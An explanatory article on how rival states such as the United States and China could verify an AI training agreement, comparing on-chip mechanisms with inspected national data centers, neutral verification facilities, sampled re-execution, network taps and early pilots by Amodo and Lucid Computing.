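# Jointly Operated and Neutral-Site Compute Facilities as an Alternative to On-Chip Verification

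## What rival states would need to check, and why chips alone may not show it

Jointly operated and neutral-site compute facilities are proposed data centers that rival states would inspect, guard or run together, so that each could confirm the others are keeping an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI). The rivals in this literature are usually the United States and China. The proposals compete with, and sometimes complement, proposals to build the checks into AI chips, so that each chip reports what it has done or where it is.

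Such an agreement would govern frontier training, the large computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. During training, a program uses an enormous body of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. This work runs on thousands of specialized chips wired together. Compute means both the chips and the calculation they perform, and people measure it in chips or total operations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for "large-scale" work at thousands of high-end chips running for multiple months. It also notes that frontier development was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips, and that states might prefer to set the threshold at that level.

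Compute attracts attention because data and algorithms are hard to police. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists three inputs to a model: data, algorithms and compute. A training set or an algorithm takes little space to store and can be copied perfectly, whereas a chip is a physical object that comes from a very concentrated supply chain and that an inspector can count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also starts from the premise that frontier developers cannot do without computing power.

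An agreement to cap training runs needs verification, because a state that complies while a rival secretly continues may end up weaker than if it had signed nothing, and the rival knows this too. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would prefer mutual restraint but neither can risk it without a way to detect cheating. They cite the example of chemical weapons, for which states put off a convention for decades until they had worked out how to verify it.

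The literature calls the state showing that it complies the Prover and the state or body checking it the Verifier, terms borrowed from computer security. In most agreements each state has both roles, which moderates its demands as Verifier because it must also submit to any power it asks for.

### Declared and undeclared computing

Baker and colleagues divide the Verifier's work into showing that declared computing follows the rules and showing that there is no large-scale undeclared computing.

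Suppose a state reports that one of its data centers spent the spring training a certain model on certain data. The report might be false, or it might be true but describe work the agreement forbids, in the hope that nobody looks closely. To catch a false report, the Verifier can use re-execution, rerunning a sample of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. The Prover first hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, to prevent it from swapping in cleaner data later. Detecting forbidden work in a true report requires testing the model, data and code against the agreement's rules. Harack and colleagues think such tests must develop enormously before states rely on them for a serious deal.

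A state could do undeclared computing on machines it has declared or on machines it has not. For declared machines, the Verifier compares the chip-hours they can supply with the chip-hours used by verified jobs. If a state declares 100,000 chips, they can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 95 percent of that, 3.6 million chip-hours remain unexplained, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running all month. Over several months, that is enough to count as large-scale under the definition above. Accounting for a high percentage of chip-hours therefore offers little reassurance when the total is large, and the same 5 percent gap could hide more computing each year as the stock of chips grows.

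Hidden machines, which researchers sometimes call "dark compute", are harder to rule out. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show that something exists by producing it, but to show that something doesn't exist, it has to gather evidence about everywhere it might be. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could train models on the seabed and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings, partly because they expect developers to get better at spreading one training run over many sites.

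A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be caught, so Baker and colleagues judge a whole verification regime by its weakest part. Joint guards at a shared facility can learn a great deal about the computing inside it but nothing about computing at other sites, so any such arrangement still needs chip tracking, satellite images or intelligence work to cover those sites.

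### What a chip could report

An on-chip mechanism is a function built into an AI chip that reports or restricts what the chip does or where it is. For example, a chip can hold a secret key that lets it prove roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends a challenge that only the holder of the key can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Using several servers narrows the area further. This check reveals only the chip's rough position and doesn't require an inspector to enter the building.

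The weak point of a location check is the chip's key, because anyone who extracts it can answer from a machine in the approved location while the chip runs somewhere else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart wrote their paper, warns in its plain-language *Summary* that current chip security was not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from doing this.

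More ambitious mechanisms would report on the work itself. Baker and colleagues describe chips that sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model, and chips that refuse to run forbidden jobs. NVIDIA's recent chips already provide some of what this requires through confidential computing, a set of hardware features that keep data hidden during processing and attest to which code ran. If all this worked, it would give a Verifier the clearest view available of a chip's activity, because every other method has to infer that activity from outside.

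### Why a rival might not believe it

New on-chip verification features would take time to introduce because they work only on new chips. Designers have to add the features, factories have to make the chips, and the chips then have to replace those already in service, which Harack and colleagues expect to take at least a few years. States could move faster by scrapping their old chips, but replacing them would be expensive. Baker and colleagues put the cost of 4 million chips, roughly the number of data center processors NVIDIA shipped in 2023, at $120 billion, or $30,000 each.

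Rival states might have to pay for verification chips more than once, since engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware. Baker and colleagues recall that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that held a high security certification, and that Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities for 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. An intelligence service would have far more resources than that student. Some devices have become harder to break, though. Hobbyists once routinely broke iPhone protections, but by 2024 the public methods worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them for years.

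If the new chips are built, a state could hand some over for examination. But a leading-edge chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image all of them and leave the chip working. An examiner can scan one layer, strip it off and scan the next, but this destroys the chip and at best produces a map of it. Nor can anyone prove that two chips are identical, so a clean result for the examined chip does not show that the installed chips are clean too.

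The chance that random teardowns would catch tampering depends on how many chips the Prover altered. If it had altered one chip in 100, and examiners could recognize the change, tearing down 300 chips at random would expose at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. If it had altered one in 100,000, a sample of that size would miss the tampering more than 99 percent of the time. Harack and colleagues worry about the second case because a single altered chip in the right place might leak everything that a whole cluster handles.

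The Verifier could instead watch the chips being made, but this could expose NVIDIA's and Huawei's designs and the production methods of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These are closely guarded trade secrets, and the governments concerned treat them as security matters. Baker and colleagues list untrusted supply chains as a special problem for any check between the United States and China. Without access to the factory, Beijing has to trust an American supplier not to give the verification circuit other functions, and Washington has to trust that Huawei's circuit works.

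Baker and colleagues allow that existing on-chip features may be secure enough, and supporters hope that open, jointly vetted designs will resolve many of the remaining concerns. Both groups still give a large role to off-chip devices, which are monitoring equipment outside the AI chip, such as a network tap or power meter. These can use older, simpler circuits that examiners can inspect, and Harack and colleagues think states might design and install them in as little as several months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) puts the device on the connection between a data center and the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the processors behind it.

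A tap on one cable proves little if another cable leaves the building unmonitored. Inspectors have to search the building for other cables and make sure that nobody adds one later, so the site matters as much as the equipment. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, and that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in.

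### The price of letting inspectors in

States are reluctant to allow inspections, often with reason. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that demonstrates compliance also exposes things a state needs to hide. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN inspectors in part because he feared they would reveal how his security apparatus worked. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification protocol, partly because serious inspections would require access to civilian biotechnology companies and their trade secrets. In 1963 the nuclear powers settled for a test ban that left out underground tests, the one category that required intrusive checks. *When the world's at stake*, a commentary in War on the Rocks, recommends this episode to anyone designing limits on AI.

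The tradeoff is sharper in one respect for AI than for nuclear weapons, because anyone who copies the file containing a model's weights has the model, while an inspector who sees a warhead cannot take it away.

The harm from exposing information depends on how sensitive it is, how far it goes beyond the question being checked, and how much of it the rival's spies already have. A check that revealed only "compliant" or "not compliant" would do the Prover almost no harm, and most designers aim for something close to that. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from the newsletter amodo, proposes that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims to check, while withholding the weights, training data and customer data.

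Researchers do not fully agree on how sensitive chip locations are. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to resist revealing where all their chips are, since an enemy could attack them. Baker and colleagues are less worried, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. That precedent carries some weight for ordinary data centers but less for military ones, because neither government ever told the other where its missile submarines were.

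### Four arrangements

Proposals that rely on the place fall into four types.

- An inspected national data center is a facility that a state keeps on its own soil and opens to foreign inspectors or monitoring equipment.
- A neutral verification facility is a data center that both sides secure, usually in a third country, and that only runs compliance checks while training stays at home.
- A shared training site with separate national runs would put frontier training itself in a jointly controlled facility, where each state would train its own models.
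- A shared training site with one common project would have the states develop advanced AI together, and Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe a version in which such development would be illegal anywhere else.

Negotiators could vary the details of ownership and guarding, but the usual forms look like this:

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Where they stand | Who guards them |
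|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected national data center | The inspected state or its companies | Its own territory | That state, with foreign inspectors or monitors |
| Neutral verification facility | Both sides, or a neutral institution | Usually a third country | Both sides together |
| Shared site, separate national runs | Each state owns its share | Probably neutral territory | Both sides together |
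| Shared site, one common project | A joint institution | Wherever the members agree | The joint institution, under the members' watch |

The two shared training sites differ from the others in what a state could do after leaving the agreement. Breakout means leaving or breaking an agreement to resume prohibited training with the compute a state still controls. A state that has only opened its own data centers to inspection keeps all its chips when it expels the inspectors, but one that has moved chips abroad may lose them. Location is not a major obstacle to moving chips, since training depends on it far less than other AI work does, as Brookings notes in *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*.

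As of early December 2026, no rival states have publicly opened a facility of any of these four types. Allies do share machines. The think tank interface counts 19 "AI Factories" in a European Union network, each with up to 25,000 H100-class chips, and *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) contains a plan for countries outside the United States and China to pool their training. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed only on a channel for AI incidents, which ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), and on a statement about human control of military AI. In late November, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), still described verification mechanisms as unevenly mature and in need of more research and testing. Harack and colleagues estimated in 2025 that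 states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

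## National data centers opened to foreign inspectors

Inspected national data centers require moving the least hardware of the four arrangements. Scher and Thiergart favor physical access mostly because it would be ready sooner. They expect states could set up a chip registry and send people to count chips in less than a year, and could run jointly monitored gates in less than two. They estimate that chips that prove their location by timed signals would take two to four years. But MIRI adds that giving foreigners access to the site requires a tighter and more detailed agreement between the parties.

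Staff at the same institute later drafted one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that the political will for it does not exist, but the draft is unusually concrete about inspections, with numbers and deadlines for most of the steps.

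### How the inspections would work

Under the draft agreement, a state would have 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster above a set size, bring the chips together in declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the chips' location, type, number, identifiers and wiring, and the state would update it at least every 90 days. One suggestion is that inspectors should be able to reach any site within 12 hours from an international airport. Companies would keep ownership of their chips. A big data center could stay where it is, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger building and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do.

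Inspectors would then compare the register with sales records from chip suppliers such as NVIDIA and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell. If sellers had shipped 500,000 chips to a country and its register listed 460,000, the government would have to show that the other 40,000 had been exported, destroyed or installed in clusters too small to register. This check is weakest when the seller is under the authority of the government being inspected, as with Huawei's sales inside China, because that government could order the company to alter its records. Under the draft, monitors would also track each new chip from fabrication to installation, which would give inspectors a second set of figures, but only for chips made after the agreement starts.

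Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors then look for a random sample of the expected chips and match their unique identifiers against the register. If a state had secretly removed 5,000 of 100,000 chips, checking 60 randomly chosen slots would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time. If it had removed only 50, inspectors would have to check nearly 6,000 slots for the same confidence. Sampling can therefore detect the large diversions that matter most for frontier training with little work, but small ones take far more. Anyone can copy an identifier printed on a case, and one that the chip reports electronically is only as reliable as the chip's own security, which inspection was meant to avoid relying on.

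A chip count is reliable only for the day of the visit. To detect later changes, inspectors can seal the racks with tamper-evident tags or enclosures and leave cameras behind. Data centers already have cameras, but Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would install their own and point them at the chips, to show whether anyone removes one, swaps it or changes the wiring. Both sides would also watch the gates where equipment enters and leaves. For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows fewer foreign visitors and more automatic equipment, although it acknowledges that other members may find this unfair.

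Repairs are the obvious way to evade inspection, because they give an operator a legitimate reason to open a sealed rack and take a chip out of the building. An operator could report a working chip as broken and use it elsewhere. To prevent this, the draft counts a broken chip as working until the coalition's technical body certifies its destruction, and it forbids owners to salvage parts without permission. Governments might also buy broken chips to give owners a reason to hand them in. Moving a working chip between sites requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the move. Few operators would leave a machine idle for two weeks whenever a part fails, so they would presumably keep registered spares on site.

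Short-notice inspections are for places where the evidence points to a violation. The host must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, foreign officials may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. The host could not carry out thousands of chips unseen in a day, but it could delete files. No state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

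A bigger weakness is that the United States and China could each veto these inspections on their own territory. According to MIRI's summary of the rules, the inspections need approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of those two countries and acts only by unanimous consensus. The other government would learn something from a veto, and the draft leaves both free to use their intelligence services, but the inspectors would not get into the building.

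### Which chips and which training runs

The draft covers any cluster with more computing power or more memory than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on the same job.

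The limits on training use total operations:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

The technical body could make exceptions for work it judges safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

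These limits determine the size of the cluster. Running at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could run small experiments, but a banned run would take impractically long.

The cap is low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and developers had by then trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Scher and colleagues chose a low number partly because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap two years from now would produce a model as capable as one from a run nine times as large today. The draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms. Counting chips doesn't help enforce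 that restriction, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

The original definition counted only computing power. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a cheater could have exploited this by spreading one training run over thousands of small clusters, each below the limit, and connecting them over the internet. The revised definition adds a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and forces the cheater to run five times as many sites, each of which needs technicians who might reveal it.

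Concentrating the chips in fewer buildings makes them easier to inspect, and easier for other states to disable if the host breaks the agreement. The paper treats concentration as an interim measure until chip-level verification is ready. It estimates that on-chip mechanisms able to withstand covert attacks by a state might be ready after two to five years of development, and that inspectors could then monitor chips wherever they are.

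### The Glass Perimeter

Naci Cankaya, a researcher at the same institute, wants to avoid relying on chips that both sides must trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* therefore treats any processor that a state did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. The proposal, called "Glass Perimeter" after the optical fiber at the data center's edge, guards the boundary without examining the chips inside.

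All data enter and leave the site through optical fiber. At the boundary, a passive splitter with no electronics sends identical copies of the signal to the host's and the inspectors' equipment. The inspectors' device records the traffic as short codes called cryptographic commitments and sends only these codes out of the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* develops this recording step in detail. The host computes the same codes from its own copy of the signal, so it would notice if the device sent anything else. Later, the inspectors choose some of the codes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data in a sealed room on the premises, where the two sides' computers check what the chips computed.

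Each side therefore relies on its own processors, and the only parts that both must trust are simple enough to examine. But the design depends heavily on guards, because a hidden cable or radio transmitter would bypass the splitter. Inspectors would continuously monitor who enters, which devices they touch, how the monitoring equipment is wired, and the ground outside, while sensors would check for suspicious radio signals and sound. Inspectors would check seals and optical parts only occasionally, at random. Cankaya does not rely on seals alone, because nobody can guarantee that a seal will defeat an adversary whose abilities are unknown.

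Occasional checks can suffice because a state that cheats has to evade every one of them to stay hidden. Cankaya raises two problems that weaken this argument. First, a government could build a copy of the whole system and practice cheating in private until its method worked reliably. Second, a code might fail to match because of cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cheating becomes safe if governments accept every mismatch as a malfunction, but the agreement soon collapses if they treat every one as a violation. The parties would need to test the system for typical errors and agree in advance on how to investigate other mismatches.

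The Glass Perimeter is still a working draft. Its targets are to use existing components, be ready in weeks or months, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet these targets. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes technical demonstrations as still in their infancy and short of talent and funding.

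### Chips that are present but misused

A chip can be used to train a banned model while it sits in its registered slot behind an unbroken seal. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* acknowledges that inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect such training, so verification would again depend on the chip itself.

Under the draft agreement, if the technical body can't tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors only have to confirm that they stay off. This would work with today's technology, but it would also shut down services that businesses and hospitals may depend on, so governments would be reluctant to use it for long.

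Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit what the chips can do together by dividing a data center into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. Training a model with 100 billion weights across many pods ordinarily requires the pods to repeatedly exchange corrections to all the weights, about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a link of one gigabit per second, a single exchange would take about 27 minutes, and training requires many thousands of them. Answering questions for a thousand users, each reading ten words a second, would need only about half a megabit per second. Inspectors can confirm the limit by examining cables and network equipment, without seeing any code.

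This is the best example of physical access replacing on-chip reporting, but it has weaknesses. Newer training methods let groups of chips work separately and exchange results only occasionally, which cuts the traffic between them by orders of magnitude. The slow links would also hamper permitted services that handle images or video. Finally, pods of 128 chips are too large for the draft agreement's low cap. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, a pod of 128 needs only three months, with no outside connection. To enforce the cap, states would need much smaller pods or some further check on the work inside them.

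Power meters could help inspectors check what the chips are doing, since training and everyday use draw electricity in different patterns. If inspectors relied on meters alone, however, an operator could easily cheat, and might accept training that runs 20 percent slower to disguise its power pattern. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so that they can record the power pattern of an approved job and later compare the meter readings with it. Inspection can thus replace chip reports fairly well for checking where chips are, but it can place only coarse limits on what they do unless the host also reveals something about the work.

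### Replacement hardware and the number of inspectors

Data center hardware changes constantly. If 5 percent of the chips failed each year at a site with 100,000, technicians would replace about 14 a day, each time opening a rack and installing a chip that nobody had checked. Every few years the owner would also install a new generation of chips, and inspectors would have to start their inventory again.

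Supporters answer that inspectors should be stationed at the sites permanently, so that they would not need to make return visits. The draft calls for continuous verification at declared sites and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. That comparison shows that permanent inspection is practical, but those inspectors work for the government of the country they inspect, so it does not show that a country would accept a rival's inspectors. Cankaya would reduce the inspection work by recording which devices technicians touch and having inspectors examine a random sample of those devices afterward.

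Staffing depends more on the number of sites than on the number of chips. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes about five people. A country with 500,000 chips spread across 1,000 sites of 500 each would therefore need 5,000 inspectors, while the same coverage of five sites of 100,000 chips each would take 25. Large sites would need more than one inspector on duty, but the total would still be far fewer inspectors. The draft lets the technical body order states to move their chips into fewer sites.

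Inspections could also be automated. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection where possible, to protect secrets and because the system would have to screen millions of jobs a day. The International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its nuclear inspectors with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

Neither reply helps much at the start, when inspectors must oversee the whole move into declared facilities. Scher and colleagues admit this could be slow, because some sites would first have to add room for more chips. They consider a staged version in which states declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 over the following 30 days. Inspectors could then begin with a few large sites, but owners of smaller clusters would have more time to hide them.

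Even a fully staffed regime leaves breakout possible. The draft considers two stronger deterrents but adopts neither, relying on milder ones instead. One would install switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. The other would move key infrastructure to third countries, where other states could seize or destroy it if its owner left the agreement.

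## Training at home, with checks run in a neutral facility

Inspectors who count chips and watch gates can't tell what the chips compute unless the host reveals something about the work. Harack and colleagues propose that the host reveal the work only to machines in a neutral verification facility. Training would stay at home, sampled records would go to the facility, and nothing would enter or leave the building without both sides' consent.

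The checks need a neutral site because both sides have secrets to protect. The Prover brings its weights, training data and code, and the Verifier brings tests, at least some of which it has to hide because a developer who knew them could train a model to pass. The Prover's government might steal the tests or falsify the results if the facility were in its country, while the model would be at risk in the Verifier's country. Harack and colleagues think a neutral host may be one of the best options, and suggest using several facilities in different countries for important checks.

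Training at home is politically easier than training abroad, because each state keeps control of its own hardware. For the same reason, this arrangement does little to prevent breakout.

### One training run from start to verdict

Suppose a state trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days and divides the run into 100,000 segments of about 78 seconds. The record of each segment contains the weights at the start, the data and code used, and the weights at the end. The check would go like this:

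1. During training, equipment in the Prover's data center turns each record into a cryptographic commitment. Both sides receive the commitment, but only the Prover keeps the record.
2. The Verifier later picks some of the commitments at random.
3. The Prover sends the matching records to the neutral facility in encrypted form. A machine there recomputes the commitments, which would differ if the Prover had changed even one digit.
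4. Code that both sides have reviewed runs each segment again from its starting weights and compares the result with the declared one. It can also apply the Verifier's secret tests to the data, code and model.
5. Both sides receive the verdict, and the facility deletes the records in a way that both can confirm.

The two sides can negotiate when the check takes place. The Verifier wants it soon, because a cheater could use a forbidden model in the meantime, while the Prover may want to wait until its data are less sensitive. Harack and colleagues describe a way to run the check before the model is first used. The training hardware would lock the finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the Verifier would release its key only after the model passed. The Prover would then have a strong reason to settle any dispute quickly, but the Verifier could withhold its key to delay a rival's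 most valuable model. The lock would be only as reliable as the hardware that applies it, such as training chips with confidential computing.

Work that uses outside tools is harder to check. If a model consults websites during training, a rerun can't reproduce what the websites returned unless the Prover recorded it, and the connection gives the Prover a way to move data in and out. Harack and colleagues think this problem may have no solution. This gap is serious because developers now build their leading models as agents that use such tools.

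### What produces the commitments

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce commitments, which states could use together so that a cheater would have to defeat both. In one, the training chips would run confidential computing and also commit to each job's inputs and outputs. States could introduce this quickly on chips that already have the feature, but the Verifier would have to trust every training chip.

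The other way is to install network equipment that commits to the data passing through it. This works with older chips and with chips that the Verifier distrusts. Recording all traffic between the chips in a pod would be impractical, so the equipment would cover only what enters and leaves each pod or the whole building. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that the cost, difficulty and timetable at scale are still unclear.

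A Prover could smuggle out results in its network traffic, because each packet carries some numbers that the sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a device that replaces these numbers with random ones. A side that chose the random numbers alone could hide a message in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

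That device is designed for data centers that answer users' requests. It is meant to keep the results of secret work from leaving, but does not directly prevent the work itself. Training is harder to monitor. Cankaya estimates that a boundary for answering requests could enclose as few as several hundred chips, while one for training might have to enclose the entire cluster. The alternative is to tap the much heavier traffic between the chips, probably by recording random samples of it. The network method is therefore less developed for frontier training than for everyday use, although frontier training is what the parties to an agreement would most want to check.

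If the network method works, the training chips need no special features. Harack and colleagues strictly require confidential computing only in the neutral facility, where the Prover's model and the Verifier's tests share a machine. Both sides would then have to trust the network equipment and the few AI chips in one building, but not every training chip. They would have to trust those few chips more, however, because a flaw in them could expose both sides' secrets. Harack and colleagues say construction could start immediately, but they know of no public solution to the facility's security problems.

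### How many records to check

The facility can be small because it checks only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, *n* random draws have a 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of catching at least one false record. If 0.1 percent of the records are false, about 3,000 draws give a 95 percent chance of catching one, and about 4,600 give 99 percent. Cankaya points out that the number of draws needed doesn't grow with the amount of computing that the Verifier monitors.

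The amount of work in each draw does matter. In the 90-day run above, each segment takes 2,160 chip-hours. Suppose the Prover invented 5 percent of the segments, which would free the equivalent of 5,000 chips for secret training. Sixty draws would have a 95 percent chance of exposing this, and a facility could rerun those 60 segments in a month with 180 chips of the same kind. If the Prover invented only 0.1 percent, the facility would have to rerun 3,000 segments for the same chance, which would take 9,000 chips running for a month.

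Dividing the run into a million shorter segments would reduce that to 900 chips, but the Prover would have to save the weights ten times as often. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the saved copies would fill two million terabytes, unless the Prover could regenerate them exactly when asked.

States may not need the stricter check to prevent secret frontier training, since 0.1 percent of this cluster is only 100 chips. They would need it for rules that a small amount of work could break, such as a ban on training with certain data.

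These figures depend on two assumptions:

- **Every piece of work has a committed record.** A job that left no record can't turn up in a sample of any size. The Verifier needs other evidence that no such jobs exist, such as a comparison of recorded work with the chips' total capacity.
- **The check recognizes every false record it sees.** If it recognized only half of them at random, the Verifier would need about 6,000 draws instead of 3,000. If it always missed one kind of cheating, extra draws wouldn't help, and a Prover that discovered the blind spot could use it for all its forbidden work.

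The calculation also treats all records as equally important. If some cover much more computing than others, the Verifier should sample records in proportion to the computing they cover. Otherwise a Prover could put its forbidden work into a few very large records.

### Smaller clusters and rooms on the premises

Baker and colleagues describe trusted clusters, small groups of chips that both sides physically secure and use to analyze evidence from network taps or sensors. In the sensor version, the cluster reruns part of the declared work, then checks whether the declared jobs add up to the amount of computing estimated from power meters and other sensors. The second step addresses the first assumption above, because unrecorded work still uses electricity.

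A partial rerun may not catch every false record. A Prover could design code or data to pass a rerun of selected parts while hiding what the full job did. Baker and colleagues list testing against this trick and building the clusters among the problems that researchers still have to solve. They expect that a capable state could evade both the on-chip and off-chip methods until such research makes substantial progress.

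Cankaya would put the checking in a sealed, air-gapped room inside each monitored data center, with no connection to outside networks except a few tightly controlled links. The room would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The clusters would all receive the same records, rerun the work and compare answers, and no verdict would leave the room unless they agreed. Their machines would have to come from different suppliers and share little code, or one flaw might affect them all.

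Even a government's own experts may struggle to secure a modern AI chip, so Cankaya divides each cluster into two parts. A simple, carefully checked computer gives the inputs to a powerful but untrusted AI chip and withholds the answer the Prover declared. The chip can't copy an answer it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation. The simple computer then compares the chip's answer with the Prover's.

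Duplicate machines and guards thus replace confidential computing. Another advantage is that the Prover's data never leave the premises, even in encrypted form.

The disadvantage is that a computer built by a rival processes the Prover's unencrypted weights, and every monitored data center needs such a room. Cankaya acknowledges that more rooms mean more places where secrets could leak, and considers having several data centers share one. The Prover would then have to send data to the shared room securely, and the design would be close to a neutral verification facility.

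The main differences between the designs are:

| Design | Source of the evidence | Where the check happens | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues, using chips | Confidential computing on the training chips | Neutral facility | The training chips and the facility's chips |
| Harack and colleagues, using networks | Network equipment | Neutral facility | The network equipment and the facility's chips |
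| Baker and colleagues, trusted clusters | Network taps, or power meters and other sensors | Small cluster that both sides secure | The monitoring devices and the cluster |
| Cankaya | Network taps whose output both sides recompute | Sealed room in each data center | Simple optical parts and the physical security |

Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make neutral facilities unnecessary. They prove mathematically that a calculation gave a certain result, without revealing the data behind it. The Prover could generate them on its own machines, so no rival's computer would handle its secrets.

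In 2025, Harack and colleagues considered these proofs too slow for use at scale, but checking only a sample makes the computation more manageable. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could make about 11,000 proofs a day, enough to show with 95 percent confidence that less than 0.03 percent of a day's requests broke the rules. That estimate is for answering requests with a fairly small model, and is a poor guide to training a frontier one.

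### The first pilots

Two companies are building parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that reruns work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, a method for comparing the original output with the rerun. Amodo has so far published results only for supporting parts of the system.

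One of these parts is the memory wipe, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. It helps show that a machine isn't keeping data from undeclared work. The Verifier sends a starting number, and the machine fills its memory with values calculated from that number, each depending on earlier ones. The Verifier then asks for values from random locations and allows about a millisecond for each reply.

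A machine that had kept something else in its memory would have to recalculate the missing values. Recalculating a value takes at least 65,536 steps, and Amodo's test processor could perform only about 40,900 in a millisecond, so the reply would come too late.

Amodo estimates from tests on H200 hardware that wiping one tray of NVIDIA's newer GB200 system would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. Including 15 terabytes of disks, the wipe could take more than 24 hours. The test disk was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged only about 160 over a full terabyte. If inspectors required a weekly wipe, it would take less than half a percent of the machine's time without the disks and about 14 percent with them. Amodo corrected its first published timings, which had left out part of a security requirement.

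The second pilot focuses on attacking the equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, at a government-funded research institute that uses them for its ordinary work. Lucid will try to verify where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model is loaded on them.

In the first version of Lucid's system, a small programmable board starts before each server and signs the server's power readings, a special network card restricts and logs traffic, and confidential computing attests to which model is loaded. Another machine in the cluster compares these records with a signed list of declared jobs. This version still relies on security features in the chips and doesn't rerun any work, although Lucid plans to add reruns.

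The institute's own team will attack the system with methods such as forged attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. It will plan the tests without showing them to Lucid, and the partners will publish the results even if the system fails. The project has 18 months to meet these targets:

- estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10 percent
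- detect any unauthorized move of the chips
- detect network traffic above the approved limits
- fix every vulnerability that the tests reveal and that rates as high or critical.

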